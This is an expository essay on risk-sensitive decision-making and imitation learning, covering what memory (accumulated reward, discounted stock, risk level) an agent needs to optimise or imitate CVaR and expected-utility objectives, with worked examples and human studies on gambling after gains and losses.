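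With an empty wallet, even the prize of 110 leaves the player below 150. Every euro won reduces the shortfall by one euro, so the player takes the option with the higher mean, 55 against 50. With 100 in the wallet, the player takes the sure 50 because it reaches the threshold exactly, while the gamble misses it by 50 half of the time. Uğurlu (2018), in *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, describes the same effect for someone who minimises costs, whose remaining problem is risk-neutral once the accumulated cost reaches the threshold. Someone who maximises CVaR can therefore look indifferent to risk when far below the threshold and very cautious just short of it. Above it, if no later reward can be negative, all actions are equally good under the objective.

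A Markov policy must gamble with the same probability $p$ whatever the outcome of the first toss. For a fixed $b$, its score is linear in $p$. CVaR is the maximum of these scores over $b$, so it is convex in $p$, and the best $p$ is either 0 or 1. Always gambling gives a CVaR of 70 euros and never gambling gives 83.33. Remembering the first toss raises the CVaR by 3.33 euros over the better of these two.

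Square-root utility has the opposite effect, as it did in the original wallet game. A person with that utility, choosing between 50 euros and the gamble for 110, would play safe if they already had up to 101.25 euros and gamble if they had more. Both people are risk-averse in the ordinary sense, so knowing only that a demonstrator is risk-averse isn't enough to determine whether the imitator should take more or less risk after a gain.

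The player in the CVaR example has to remember both the winnings $y$ and the threshold $b$ fixed at the start, or just the difference between them, $d=b-y$, which becomes $d-r$ after each reward $r$. (Some other methods keep track of a changing risk level instead.) If the player calculates a new threshold after the first toss, remembering the winnings doesn't help. The sure 50 then has a CVaR of 50 and the gamble has a CVaR of 36.67, whatever the first toss paid. The player therefore takes the 50 every time, which is the best Markov policy.

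Imitation is harder because a recording shows the rewards but not the threshold $b$. If all the episodes begin in the same way and the demonstrator always sets the same $b$, accumulated reward is enough. But the best threshold depends on the starting state, and money the demonstrator had before planning affects choices differently from money won afterwards, so an imitator also needs to know when the count began. If the player walks in with 100 euros and then plans, every possible total and the threshold rise by 100, and the choices stay the same. The 100 euros from the coin toss do change the choice, because the player had already set the threshold.

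Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a person could avoid the inconsistency by describing their caution with a choice of $b$ instead of $\alpha$. The person would then always minimise the expected shortfall below what remains of the threshold, and would never have a reason to revise the plan. This seems a natural description of someone with a sum in mind, such as a rent payment, though it leaves open how people set such thresholds.

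In Bäuerle and Ott's numerical example, the best plan changes with the risk level. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. At a risk level of about 0.88, the best plan is to stake everything in every game, which leaves the gambler with 160 units or nothing. At 0.025, the best plan is never to bet. At about 0.51, the best plan's worst outcomes averaged 12.31 units in 100,000 simulated runs, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for staking everything.

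A local search for the best $b$ can go wrong because, as Bäuerle and Ott point out, the function of $b$ being optimised need not be convex when one minimises costs. In the two-toss example, the score stays at 70 for every threshold between 200 and 210, so a search that starts there and looks for small improvements will find none. A sufficiently fine grid of thresholds still comes as close to the best score as desired, because the function's slope, in terms of rewards, always lies between $1-1/\alpha$ and 1.

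### Carrying the sum under discounting

With a discount factor $\beta$ below 1, later rewards count for less, and the agent must know how much less. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add the current factor $\beta^t$ to the state as a third component, alongside the discounted sum $y$. This state is enough for every continuous increasing utility.

Often one number is enough. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call it the stock. It starts at a chosen value $c_0$, and after a reward $r$ the next stock is

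$$c'=\frac{c+r}{\beta}.$$

Dividing by $\beta$ keeps accumulated reward in the units of the present step. For example, suppose $\beta=\tfrac12$, the only reward available is 2, and the agent wants a discounted return of exactly 0.25. It starts with a stock of $-0.25$. While it waits, the stock doubles to $-0.5$, then $-1$, then $-2$, when collecting the reward brings it to zero. The agent can tell from the stock when to collect, so it doesn't need to track time. For CVaR, $c_0$ is $-b$, so the stock is the negative of the return still needed to reach $b$. Bäuerle and Ott used the same update for a remaining cost threshold.

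If $G_t$ is the return still to come, discounted to step $t$, then

$$c_t+G_t=\beta^{-t}\,(c_0+G_0).$$

The agent's objective is defined on $c_0+G_0$, but the agent works with $c_t+G_t$, which must be multiplied by $\beta^t$ to give $c_0+G_0$. For some objectives, this factor doesn't affect which action is best. The expected shortfall of $\beta^t x$ is $\beta^t$ times the expected shortfall of $x$, so the factor cancels when the agent compares actions. With square-root utility, the factor becomes $\sqrt{\beta^t}$ and also cancels. The discounted CVaR policy that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe keeps the distance from the threshold and the discount factor separately, but only their ratio matters. Under exponential utility the factor doesn't cancel, as the lottery series in the previous section showed, so the agent still needs to know the step.

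Ávila Pires and colleagues give general conditions for this approach. Like Marthe and colleagues, they study dynamic programming that stores whole return distributions, but they include the stock in the state. For a finite horizon, they require the objective to have two properties. Indifference to mixtures means that if one collection of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting point, it remains at least as good when the starting point is random. Indifference to discounting means that multiplying all the outcomes of two distributions by $\beta$ never reverses their order. If either property fails, there is a task in which the procedure chooses a suboptimal policy even when it starts from the optimal return distributions. They no longer need the translation property, which restricted the method without augmentation to linear and exponential utilities, because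 the stock now records the shift.

For an expected utility with function $f$, the first property always holds. The second holds exactly when some constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$f(\beta x)=\kappa f(x)+(1-\kappa)f(0)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

Without discounting this is trivial, so the procedure can optimise every expected utility over a finite horizon.

An infinite horizon with discounting is harder. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the procedure works in this case if the objective also satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between two return distributions. They don't know whether this exact condition is necessary, but they show that something like it is. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the probability of a return above zero, and at each step can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait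 and receive no reward for that step. Waiting one more step doesn't lower this probability, because a discounted reward of 1 is still positive. The procedure can therefore choose to wait at every step and never collect the reward.

Some natural objectives lack the first property. CVaR does, which is why the search for $b$ has to happen outside the dynamic programme. Another example is minimising the Wasserstein distance to a given return distribution, which is how Lazzati and Metelli measure an imitator's success. Suppose the target is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a coin toss leads to one of two states, in each of which the agent can choose a sure 0 or a sure 1. Within each state, 0 and 1 are equally far from the target. But choosing 0 in one state and 1 in the other matches the target exactly, while choosing 0 in both does not.

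The augmented state still contains enough information, so the failure lies in the method of computation. In the augmented process, as in the original, a Markov policy can match the occupancy measure of any history-dependent policy. Without discounting, the final value of the accumulated reward $y$ is the return, so two policies that reach each final value with the same probability have the same return distribution. An imitator can therefore match any demonstrator's undiscounted return distribution using the state, the step and the accumulated reward, though it may have to randomise.

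### Can a neural network learn to use the stock?

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a learning agent called DηN (pronounced "din") by adding the stock as an input to an existing deep reinforcement learning method that estimates quantiles of the return. They first tested it on 4-by-4 grids, with 30 independent training runs and 200 evaluation episodes per setting. During training, they drew the starting stock at random so one network would learn to act well for many targets.

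In one grid with no randomness, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and $-1$ in another, with a discount factor of 0.997. Its objective was to get as close as possible to a requested return. It averaged 6.95 when asked for 7, 3.00 when asked for 3, and $-7.87$ when asked for $-8$. The largest average error among the eight requests was 0.15. In a second grid, with a discount factor of 0.5 and only the positive reward, it matched all five requested returns to two decimal places by timing its visits to the rewarding cell.

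A third grid tested CVaR. The agent could take a safe exit with a small reward, or a risky exit with a higher average payoff, reachable only through cells that imposed a loss half the time. The same trained network took the safe exit at low levels of $\alpha$ and chose the risky one more often as $\alpha$ rose. In some episodes, however, it collected nothing, which is a bad result at any $\alpha$. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the estimated returns. The network sometimes predicted no shortfall for any action, so it chose at random, and its stock became more negative with every step until no future reward could make up for it.

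Another experiment used the reverse of CVaR, the average of the best fraction of returns. One path gave the highest possible return, about 4.5, with probability 1/8 and nothing with the same probability. An agent that always followed this path to the end would get nothing 12.5% of the time, but the trained agent got nothing only about 3% of the time. After missing an early reward, the agent could no longer reach the top return, so the objective no longer distinguished between its actions and it wandered at random into cells with sure rewards. An imitator could mistake this for a deliberate change of plan.

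The most demanding test used the Atari game Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth and score when the other misses. The agent had to finish with a requested discounted score difference, which sometimes meant letting its opponent score. One network handled all the requests, and the figures are averages over 12 training runs.

| Requested score | Average achieved | Average error |
|---|---|---|
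| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent missed the request for 4 because it had too little useful training data for such high scores. They also had to shorten the games from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, by which time discounting has reduced a point to about a third of its value and later actions would hardly affect the result. The Pong experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can use a running total together with images, but rather weak evidence about long tasks.

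The Pong result depended on a technique called stock editing. The stock doesn't affect how the game behaves, so the agent could reuse a recorded sequence of play with a different starting stock and recalculate the later ones. This let it learn about many stocks from the same play, and attempts to reproduce the result without it failed. An imitator can't freely expand its demonstrations this way, because the demonstrator might have chosen other actions if the stock had been different.

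### The cost of exact and rounded totals

The augmented process can have a huge number of states. Suppose the reward at step $h$ is either 0 or $2^{-h}$. No two sequences of rewards then have the same sum, so after 30 steps there are more than a billion possible totals, and each extra step doubles the number. If each reward is instead a whole number of euros from 0 to 100, 30 steps produce at most 3,001 totals, because many sequences share a sum.

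When the number of possible totals grows exponentially with the horizon, the planner can reduce it by rounding rewards. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the planner rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/150. Over 30 steps, the total is off by at most 0.1 and can take only 4,501 values. If two returns never differ by more than 0.1, neither do their CVaRs. The best policy for the rounded problem therefore has a CVaR within 0.2 of the original optimum, because rounding can change that policy's CVaR by up to 0.1 and the optimal policy's by up to 0.1. In general, keeping the loss within $\delta$ over $H$ steps requires about $H^2/\delta$ totals, which grows only with the square of the horizon. Rounding also helps an imitator that learns from recordings, because it puts more examples into each augmented state.

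The guarantee depends on the utility function. If its slope never exceeds $L$, the loss in expected utility from rounding is at most $L\delta$. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so small totals need a finer grid. When the person wants to reach a target, rounding can fail completely. A total that just reaches the target may round to a value just below it, which drops the utility from 1 to 0.

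For CVaR, if the state contains the distance to go, one backward pass gives the smallest expected shortfall for every distance on the grid. The outer search can then look up the result for each threshold instead of solving a new problem. For the same reason, Ávila Pires and colleagues could run one trained network at several risk levels.

An episode without a fixed length needs an additional approximation. In *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016) consider a robot that has to reach a location before a deadline, where moving faster increases the chance of failure. They assume that every step has a positive cost and that the robot can still reach the end of its task from any state, whichever actions it takes. They can then impose a time limit and divide the accumulated cost into a grid, with as small an error as they like.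 Existing methods for discounted problems with an infinite horizon use similar approximations. According to *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), they typically convert the problem into a risk-neutral one with a continuous state, then divide that state into a grid or approximate the value function.

A larger state needn't mean a correspondingly larger need for data. Chávez and Li study a planner that doesn't know the transition probabilities but can draw samples of what follows any action in any state. Their results cover static risk measures that, like CVaR, one can write as a minimum over expected utilities of cost. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, the planner needs a number of samples of the order of

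$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^4L^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of original states and actions, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $L$ limits the slope of the utility. For utilities of the total, this improves on an earlier bound by a factor of about $H^3$.

The number of possible totals doesn't appear in the formula because the rule for adding a cost to a running sum is known, so the planner only has to learn how the original states change. Risk aversion still raises the requirement through $L$, which is $1/\alpha$ for CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this general bound is 400 times as large as for the mean. The bound also assumes that the planner can try any action in any state, whereas an imitator has only the situations its demonstrator reached, with the totals the demonstrator had at the time.

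## Can a different summary of the past replace accumulated reward?

A running total can grow without limit, and the right grid for discretising it depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the task. For agents that maximise CVaR, many researchers have preferred to store a current risk level, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at $\alpha$ and changes after each transition. This relies on a theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler about how CVaR splits across the possible next states. Chow, Tamar and colleagues built an algorithm on the theorem in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). Others adopted the algorithm widely, but the paper's central claim, that the algorithm finds optimal policies, turned out to be false.

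### Splitting the worst cases between branches

Suppose an agent wins 200 euros if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent's policy is to take a second fair toss that either wins 400 euros or loses 100. The worst half of all episodes is every episode that loses 100 euros and half of those that win 200, so the CVaR at level 0.5 is their average, 50 euros.

One can reach the same number branch by branch. The worst half contains half of the heads episodes, which average 200, and the worse half of the tails episodes, which average −100. The average of the two is again 50. In general, let $p(s')$ be the probability of each next state $s'$, and let $y(s')$ be the share of the episodes through $s'$ that belong to the worst fraction $\alpha$ overall. For a fixed policy, Pflug and Pichler's theorem states that

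$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_{y}\;\frac1\alpha\sum_{s'}p(s')\,y(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y(s')}(G\mid s'),$$

where each share lies between 0 and 1 and $\sum_{s'}p(s')\,y(s')=\alpha$. The minimum picks out the worst episodes, because any other shares would bring in better ones. When the process moves to $s'$, the risk level changes from $\alpha$ to $y(s')$.

Chow and colleagues also interpret the level as a limit on an imaginary opponent. They prove that CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the mean return when this opponent may multiply the probability of any complete path by up to $1/\alpha$. At level 0.5, the opponent can double probabilities. If it raises the chance of tails from one half to certainty, it can't change the probabilities of what follows, so the level after tails is 1, where CVaR is just the mean.

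Their algorithm uses value iteration, applying this formula to every pair of state and risk level until the values stop changing. In each update, the agent picks the best action and the opponent picks the worst shares. The same grid of risk levels from 0 to 1 works for every task, and linear interpolation estimates the values between grid points. A single run gives values and policies for all starting risk levels, and Chow and colleagues claimed that these policies were optimal.

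### A task where value iteration goes wrong

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the algorithm can return a bad policy no matter how fine the grid is. In one of the paper's examples, heads again pays 200. After tails, the agent can now pass and receive nothing, take a small gamble that pays 400 or costs 100 with equal probability, or take a large gamble that pays 600 with probability 3/4 and costs 600 with probability 1/4. The table gives the true CVaR of each policy.

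| Starting level | Pass | Small gamble | Large gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 66.67 | 100 | 133.33 |

At a starting level of 0.5, the agent should take the small gamble. But value iteration never selects it. If the level after tails is below 0.5, passing has the highest CVaR of the three options, and if it is above 0.5, the large gamble does. At exactly 0.5, passing and the large gamble tie at 0, while the small gamble scores −100. If $y$ is the level after tails, the level after heads must be $1-y$, and the formula gives a total of

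$$200-200y \ \text{ for } y\le 0.5, \qquad 400y-100 \ \text{ for } y\ge 0.5.$$

The minimum is 100, at $y=0.5$. The algorithm therefore returns a CVaR of 100 and selects either passing or the large gamble, both of which have a true CVaR of 0.

The error arises because the recursion lets the agent react to the opponent. Suppose the agent passes after tails. The worst half of all episodes is then simply the tails episodes, which all return 0. In the recursion, the opponent gains nothing by selecting all of them, because this would raise the level after tails to 1, where the agent would switch to the large gamble with its mean of 300. The real agent doesn't switch. It arrives at level 0.5, passes, and gets nothing every time. CVaR requires the agent to fix its policy before the opponent chooses the shares. The recursion reverses the order, and since

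$$\max_\pi\min_y \;\le\; \min_y\max_\pi,$$

it can only overestimate.

Hau and colleagues point out that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. If the large gamble wins or loses 10,000 instead of 600, the recursion still gives it the same value as passing at level 0.5, although its true CVaR is −2,350. They also show that the failure can occur at any starting level strictly between 0 and 1.

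Their result doesn't affect methods based on accumulated reward. With a threshold of 200, the expected shortfall is 100 for passing, 100 for the large gamble and 75 for the small one, so the threshold method selects the small gamble and correctly scores it at $200-75/0.5=50$. The counterexample also doesn't contradict Pflug and Pichler's theorem, for which Hau and colleagues give a new proof. The recursion gives the exact CVaR of any policy that always takes the same option after tails, whatever the level.

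### Risk levels that contradict each other

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that the recursion can also fail when it only evaluates a given policy, if that policy's actions depend on the risk level. They call the recursion's value minus the policy's true CVaR the evaluation gap. It is never negative, and in the example above it is 100.

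Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point in every possible episode so that three conditions hold. First, the level must start at $\alpha$ and end at 1 for episodes in the worst fraction $\alpha$, at 0 for the rest, and in between for episodes that count only partly. Second, at each step, the probability-weighted average of the levels of the possible next states must equal the current level. Third, the policy must prescribe, at each assigned level, the action that the agent actually took. Such an assignment needs to exist for only one correct way of selecting the worst episodes.

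In the example, no assignment exists. When the agent passes after tails, all the tails episodes belong to the worst half, so they must end at level 1. Nothing random happens after the pass, so the level on reaching tails must already be 1. But at level 1 the policy takes the large gamble instead of passing.

Another risk-level policy takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 or more and passes at lower levels. The recursion values it at 50, which is its true CVaR and the highest any policy can achieve. Risk levels can therefore describe an optimal policy for this starting level, but value iteration chooses a different policy, which it wrongly values at 100. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has an accurate description of this kind.

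Even perfect evaluation wouldn't produce one policy for all starting levels. After tails, the agent's best option is to pass if it started at 0.25, take the small gamble if it started at 0.5, and take the large gamble if it started at 0.75. Under each of these policies, exactly half of the tails episodes are among the worst cases, so the level after tails is always 0.5. An agent that knows only the state and this level therefore can't tell which of the three actions is best.

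The distance to the CVaR threshold separates the three cases, because their best thresholds are 0, 200 and 600. A single policy based on that distance covers all three, so Godbout and Durand seem too pessimistic when they describe the accumulated-reward method as limited to one starting level.

Risk levels pose a more basic problem for an imitator, which can add up the rewards in a recording but can't read the risk level from it. Calculating the level requires the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's plan for the rest of the episode, and that plan is what the imitator is trying to learn.

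The risk level works well for one other objective, value-at-risk. Value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the highest total that the return falls below with probability at most $\alpha$. An agent that accepts a 10% chance of missing its target can allow a 20% chance after tails and none after heads, or any other split that averages 10%. Here the agent itself chooses both the split and its actions to maximise the target, so the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues prove that this recursion finds an optimal policy, correcting some details of an earlier version by Li, Zhong and Brandeau.

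### A running total within fixed limits

A running total can also have a bounded range, which was the main practical attraction of the risk level. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026), the agent stores a budget $z$ that follows the same rule as the stock in the previous section. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the agent can clip the budget at $\pm r_{\max}/(1-\beta)$ without any loss, because beyond those limits no future rewards could move it across zero. These limits still depend on the task and widen as $\beta$ approaches 1, so the risk level is still somewhat more convenient.

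Muni and colleagues also change when the agent receives credit. Bäuerle and Ott's method gives no reward until the end, when the agent pays for its shortfall. When a reward $r$ arrives, the new version credits the agent with the resulting reduction in its shortfall:

$$\tilde r=\max(-z,0)-\max(-(z+r),0).$$

Without discounting, an agent that still needs 100 euros and receives 30 gets credit for 30. If it then receives 90, it gets credit for only the remaining 70. Chávez and Li's step-by-step utilities work the same way.

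The change matters most when episodes never end. With Bäuerle and Ott's update, value iteration that starts from zero stays at zero, because the update adds no reward at any step. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is that update's only bounded solution. Their own update has the correct values as its only bounded solution, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\beta$, whatever the bounded starting guess.

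They also limit the damage from rounding. If all rewards are zero or negative, which a constant shift can ensure, and the agent rounds its budget down to a grid with spacing $\Delta$, its CVaR falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta}{(1-\beta)\,\alpha}.$$

At $\beta=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.1$ this is $190\Delta$, so a spacing of 0.01 keeps the loss below 2.

In a simulation, a robot crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per crater. With 5,000 possible budgets, it entered fewer craters as $\alpha$ fell, and at low $\alpha$ it achieved a better CVaR than a risk-neutral robot. A version that learned from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities, mostly matched the calculated policies but deviated slightly for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes. Muni and colleagues tested only small problems that fit in a table, so it is still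 unknown how well the method works with neural networks. The new rewards don't change which policies are optimal, so an imitator still needs to record the same information.

### What to remember when the total isn't what matters

Accumulated reward works for CVaR and expected utility because these objectives depend on the total. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) instead minimises the CVaR of the largest single cost in an episode. The paper applies this to stormwater, where the highest water level indicates the extent of a flood better than the sum of all the levels. The agent remembers the largest cost so far, $m$, and updates it to $\max(m,c)$ after a cost $c$. As with accumulated cost, the method solves the problem for each threshold and then searches over thresholds.

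For example, suppose an operator has one hour left to manage. One setting holds the water at 1.5 metres, and another leads to 1.0 or 1.9 metres with equal probability. If the highest level so far is 0.5 metres, the uncertain setting is better because its expected peak is 1.45 metres, against 1.5 for the steady setting. If the water has already reached 1.2 metres, the uncertain setting leads to a peak of 1.2 or 1.9, an average of 1.55, so the steady setting is better. This operator minimises the average peak and has no aversion to risk, but still needs to remember the highest level so far.

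When the only possible harm is an accident, the running maximum is a single bit recording whether it has happened. Other objectives require more memory. Suppose a person gathers food and water and values only the amount of whichever is scarcer. With 3 units of food and 1 of water, the person should look for water next, and with 1 of food and 3 of water, for food, although the sum is 4 in both cases. The person therefore needs a separate total for each good. The number of possible summaries grows quickly with the number of goods, since 100 possible totals for each of three goods make a million combinations. If the person would always exchange the goods at fixed rates, one weighted total would be enough. Someone with discounted exponential utility needs to track only the time, as the lottery series showed.

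### A test for any summary

A summary of the past is sufficient if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent can update it at each step from the old summary and the latest state, action, reward and next state.
2. If two histories reach the same state at the same time with the same summary, the objective ranks all possible continuations in the same order after both.

The second condition assumes that the ranking after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. This is true of expected utility, and of CVaR once the threshold is fixed. The same backward argument as for accumulated reward then shows that a policy that uses the state, the time and the summary can do as well as one that uses the full history.

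The risk level for CVaR fails the second condition, because three agents can reach tails with the same risk level of 0.5 and still rank the options differently. It also fails the first, because updating it requires knowing the plan for the rest of the episode.

A summary can be good enough for one decision and still fail the first condition. In the wallet game with square-root utility, the person only needs to know at the last choice whether the wallet holds more than 6.25 euros. But a summary that records only this is not enough if more money may arrive before then. Wallets holding 3 and 5 euros have the same summary, yet adding 2 euros to each brings only the second above 6.25.

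The full history always passes the test, so the aim is to find the smallest summary that does. That summary depends on how the demonstrator ranks outcomes.

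## Do people's risky choices depend on earlier gains and losses?

The wallet game is based on the intuition that people gamble more freely when they already have money. Lazzati and Metelli collected data on this from 15 members of their lab. Their task had five steps and four levels: Low, Medium, High and Top. At each step, participants could stay at their level and collect 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros, depending on the level. They could instead collect double that amount with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. Everyone started at Medium and knew all the odds and payments.

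The 15 participants stated what they would do in 33 situations instead of playing the game. Each situation was described by a level, a step and the total money collected so far. For example, nine situations were at the Medium level on the fourth step, with totals between 0 and 400 euros. Ten participants gave history-dependent answers, meaning that their choice changed with the total while the level and step stayed the same.

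This is the only human study here designed with imitation in mind, but its evidence is weak. With 15 people, the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 38% to 88%. A single changed answer was enough to classify a policy as history-dependent, and the study asked no question twice, so it can't distinguish a real reaction to the money from a change of mind. Every question also stated the total, which may have prompted people to use it. Because the questions varied only the total, the study can't show whether people also care about the order of their wins and losses.

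Lazzati and Metelli then compared four utility functions. For each one, they calculated how far a participant's policy fell short of the highest possible expected utility.

| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| The participant's own, from eight separate lottery questions | 22% |
| Linear | 28% |
| Square | 45% |

They conclude that a square-root utility describes these people better than risk neutrality does. But the measure favours concave functions. Someone who always ends up with half of what they could have earned falls short by 29% under a square-root utility, 50% under a linear one and 75% under a squared one, whatever their attitude to risk.

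Square-root utility also can't explain why the answers changed with the total. At Medium on the fourth step, cashing in twice adds 120 euros with probability 4/5 and 60 otherwise, while climbing first adds 200 with probability 1/3 and 60 otherwise. A person with square-root utility should cash in whether they have 0 or 400 euros. Under linear, square-root or square utility, the best action in all 33 situations depends only on the level and the step. The ten participants may have been much more risk-averse than square-root utility implies, had a target in mind, or been inconsistent.

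### House money and breaking even

*Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (Thaler and Johnson, 1990) reported that people in experiments with real money took more risk after a gain, as though gambling with the casino's money. After a loss, they were especially attracted to options that offered a chance to break even.

Both patterns involve a reference point, the amount that a person counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Remembering accumulated reward is enough to copy such a person only if the recording starts at their reference point. If someone lost 100 euros yesterday and still counts that loss, they break even when today's total reaches 100 euros, not at zero.

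In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point instead of as final wealth, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. The value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, so researchers often use it to explain caution after a gain and risk-taking after a loss. The caution after a gain conflicts with the house money effect, in which people take more risk after a gain.

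The evidence on whether people take more risk after gains is mixed. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, call this house money effect robust, but Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, review studies in both directions. For instance, bettors at a horse track took more risk after winning. Futures traders who had gained in the morning took less risk in the afternoon, though another study of a similar market found the opposite. Results after losses also conflict.

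Merkle and colleagues model people as keeping a mental account, a running balance of gains and losses. A loss normally counts $\lambda$ times as much as an equal gain. However, losses covered by earlier winnings count at face value, and gains that make up for earlier losses are multiplied by $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda=2$ and a person can bet 1 euro on the roll of a die, with a one-in-six chance of a net gain of 6 euros.

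| Balance in euros | Value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | $12/6-10/6=+0.33$ | bet |
| −3 | $9/6-10/6=-0.17$ | refuse |
| 0 | $6/6-10/6=-0.67$ | refuse |
| 1 or more | $6/6-5/6=+0.17$ | bet |

This person bets when ahead or far behind, and otherwise refuses. An imitator could copy these choices if it knew the person's balance, but would make mistakes if it knew only whether they were winning or losing.

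### Whether the money has changed hands

*The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) offers an explanation for the conflicting results after losses. People avoid risk after a realised loss, when the money has left their account, but take more risk after a paper loss, which they might still recover.

Merkle and colleagues repeated his main experiment with 203 participants. Each received an envelope containing 8 euros and could stake up to 2 euros on each of four die rolls, with the odds in the table above. After the third roll, half of the participants settled up in cash, while the others only saw their results on a screen. The next table gives the average stakes in euros.

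| Earlier rolls | Settled in cash? | People | Third stake | Fourth stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three losses | No | 57 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Three losses | Yes | 58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| At least one win | No | 35 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| At least one win | Yes | 36 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the replication, settling up after three losses lowered the fourth stake by 16 cents relative to not settling up. This difference was smaller than the 38 cents Imas had found and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). After paper losses, participants raised their stakes by only 4 cents, compared with 23 cents in Imas's study, so the replication gives little support to the idea that people chase paper losses. The effect after wins was a little larger, at 22 cents, and was significant, as was the effect for gains and losses combined.

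The effect seems to need bets with a small chance of a large prize. Merkle and colleagues found no significant effect among 304 further participants, whose bets offered either even odds or a likely small gain with an unlikely larger loss. Nielsen (2019) also found little difference between paper and realised outcomes in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, where participants tended to choose bets with a likely small gain and an unlikely larger loss. Her participants took more risk after gains and less after losses.

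Where the effect does occur, an imitator must remember more than accumulated reward. Two people can have lost the same amount in the same game and stake different sums because only one of them has paid up. A running total that returns to zero at each settlement would distinguish them, if the recording shows when settlements happened. The moment of settlement isn't always obvious. *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, a 2021 analysis of slot-machine records, treats a gambler's balance as realised when they leave the casino.

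An imitator may need to remember more than a running total that resets when losses are realised. Merkle and colleagues predicted that realising losses would return people to their original risk attitude, but those who had realised three losses staked 22 cents less on the fourth roll than on the first. The researchers took this as evidence that realised losses still matter. It isn't conclusive, since stakes also fell by 16 cents among those with paper losses.

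### A gambler with a plan

The people described so far evaluated one bet at a time. In 2012, the economist Nicholas Barberis modelled a casino visitor who plans ahead. The visitor can make a limited number of fair $1 bets and leave at any time. The visitor's choices follow cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory in which people also overweight unlikely extreme outcomes.

Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, use Barberis's numbers, under which a gain of $x$ dollars has a value of $x^{0.95}$ and a loss of $x$ dollars has a value of $-1.5\,x^{0.95}$. The gambler replaces a probability $p$ with the weight

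$$w(p)=\frac{\sqrt p}{(\sqrt p+\sqrt{1-p})^2},$$

so 1/8 becomes 0.213, 1/4 becomes 0.268 and 1/2 becomes 0.354. A single fair bet has a value of $0.354-1.5\times 0.354=-0.18$, so the gambler refuses it.

Now suppose that three bets are available, and the gambler plans to continue while ahead and stop as soon as they are level or behind. They lose 1 dollar with probability 1/2, break even with probability 1/4, and win 1 or 3 dollars with probability 1/8 each. The theory applies weights to the chance of winning at least a given amount, so the plan's value is

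$$w(\tfrac14)+(3^{0.95}-1)\,w(\tfrac18)-1.5\,w(\tfrac12)=0.13.$$

This is positive, so the gambler starts to play. The plan turns fair bets into something like a lottery ticket, with frequent small losses and a rare larger prize.

After the first bet, the gambler wants to do the reverse of the plan, which was to stop after a loss and continue after a win. If the gambler wins, leaving with 1 dollar has a value of 1, but continuing with the plan has a value of only 0.85. The chance of winning 3 dollars has risen from 1/8, which the gambler overweights by 70%, to 1/4, which they overweight by only 7%. If the gambler loses, leaving has a value of −1.5, while one more bet has a value of −1.02 because it might recover the lost dollar.

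To copy a gambler who recalculates like this, an imitator needs the winnings since the start and the number of bets left. A gambler who keeps to an initial plan might need to remember more. Barberis's original plans use only the time and current winnings. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a gambler can sometimes do better by also considering the order of wins and losses, or by tossing a coin to decide.

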